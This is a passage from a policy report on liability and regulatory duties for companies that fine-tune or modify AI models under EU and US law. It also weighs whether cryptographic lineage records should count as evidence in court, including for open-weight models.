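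Separate rules cover *high-risk* systems, such as those that affect access to jobs or credit. A company that substantially modifies such a system, or turns another system into one, becomes its provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, strengthened the original provider's duty to help the new one. The original provider must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly stated that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. Suppliers of models and other components must also agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and access they will give.

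These rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of regulated products. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibility along the value chain.

The duties for general-purpose models have been enforceable since 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks after enforcement began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A company that builds on a model can also complain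 to the office about the model's provider (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

None of these texts requires cryptographic evidence. Article 53 comes closest, with a power to set measurement methods that make documentation "comparable and verifiable", mainly for computing power and energy use. A chain of proofs that carries a running total of computing power would suit that purpose well. Article 53 also lets a provider that follows neither a code of practice nor a European standard show compliance by other adequate means, which could include a voluntary lineage record.

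### Compensation, and the law in the United States

The AI Act regulates companies, but national law and the revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, determine who compensates an injured user in the EU. The directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, an injured person must show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. It isn't liable if it shows that the defect is in a part its modification didn't affect.

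That defence fits a machine better than a neural network. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the fine-tuner may have no untouched part to point to. The closest substitute would be a retest of B that shows the same dangerous answers. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the companies then divide the cost. The lineage record would probably matter most when the companies dispute their shares.

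The United States has no federal statute that assigns duties specifically to companies that modify someone else's model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The total includes fine-tuning and other material modifications, but the law covers only companies that use that much computing power themselves, which excludes nearly every fine-tuner. The original 2024 version of Colorado's AI Act assigned duties to anyone who intentionally and substantially modifies an AI system, but legislators postponed it before it took effect.

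The AI LEAD Act, a bill U.S. Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let courts hold a deployer that substantially modifies a system liable as a developer. Neither these state laws nor the bill requires cryptographic proof of a model's origin.

### Whether lineage should count in court

The best argument for using lineage records in liability cases is that they protect honest companies. A base developer can show that a dangerous model differs from the one it released, and a fine-tuner can show that it inherited a fault. The records also make it harder for a company that has signed and dated its commitments to claim later that it never used the base checkpoint or that it trained on different data.

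The main danger is that the records will shift blame to fine-tuners. Pretraining will usually remain unproved, so a typical record would describe the fine-tuner's work in detail but contain only a claim about the base developer's. Investigators would tend to find faults where they had evidence to examine, and the fine-tuner may also be the smaller company, with less money for lawyers and experts.

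Cost could add to this imbalance. By the earlier estimates of proving time and GPU prices, proving a stage of 1,000 updates would cost roughly $5,500 to $11,000, which many companies could afford but some hobbyists and university groups could not. If courts treated a missing proof as suspicious, they would favour whoever could pay for one. They could instead give weight to dated commitments and preserved checkpoints, which take little computing power and are more useful for finding the cause of a harm.

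The proofs can keep the weights and data hidden, which weakens the trade-secret objection, but a record may still reveal which models the deployed model was built from and the methods used. Testing old checkpoints exposes more than the record does. The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover only information the authorities obtain, so they don't protect what a company has to show a rival in court.

A company may also decide that keeping evidence is risky. Under the directive, a court can presume that a product was defective if the defendant refuses to disclose relevant evidence, but it can disclose only what it has kept. Unless the law also requires companies to preserve checkpoints, a cautious lawyer might advise deleting them.

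### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes the weights of a base checkpoint B usually takes no part in what others do with them. Its own contribution is easy to document, because anyone can hash and test B, and the developer can't quietly replace the copies that people have already downloaded. But it can't make modifiers keep records, and some of them are anonymous. If a harmful model appears with no record, only statistical comparison can suggest that it descends from B.

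The developer could write a licence that requires modifiers to publish proofs, but might then lose an exemption under the AI Act. The Act exempts openly licensed models without systemic risk from Article 53's two documentation duties, though not from those on copyright and training content. Under the Commission's guidelines, an open licence can require attribution and sharing under the same terms, and can include proportionate safety restrictions, but a requirement to publish expensive proofs might disqualify it.

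The Digital Omnibus requires a written agreement, with an exemption for openly licensed tools and components but not for general-purpose models. It's unclear how a developer would make such an agreement with thousands of companies that download its model without contacting it, unless the licence itself counts.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) compares regulating modifiers directly with requiring base developers to reduce the risks of modification. It predicts that rules for base developers will be necessary, partly because modifiers are so numerous and varied that regulating them directly may be impractical. Once the weights are public, the base developer can't stop anyone from changing them, so it has to take most precautions before release. For example, it could test how much fine-tuning it takes to remove the model's safeguards.

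The proof of a later stage can also be evidence against the base developer. If it covers only 50 updates on harmless-looking data, and the fine-tuned model S is dangerous while the base model B is not, then the fine-tuner made the model dangerous, but with very little training. An injured user could reasonably argue that the base developer should have foreseen this.
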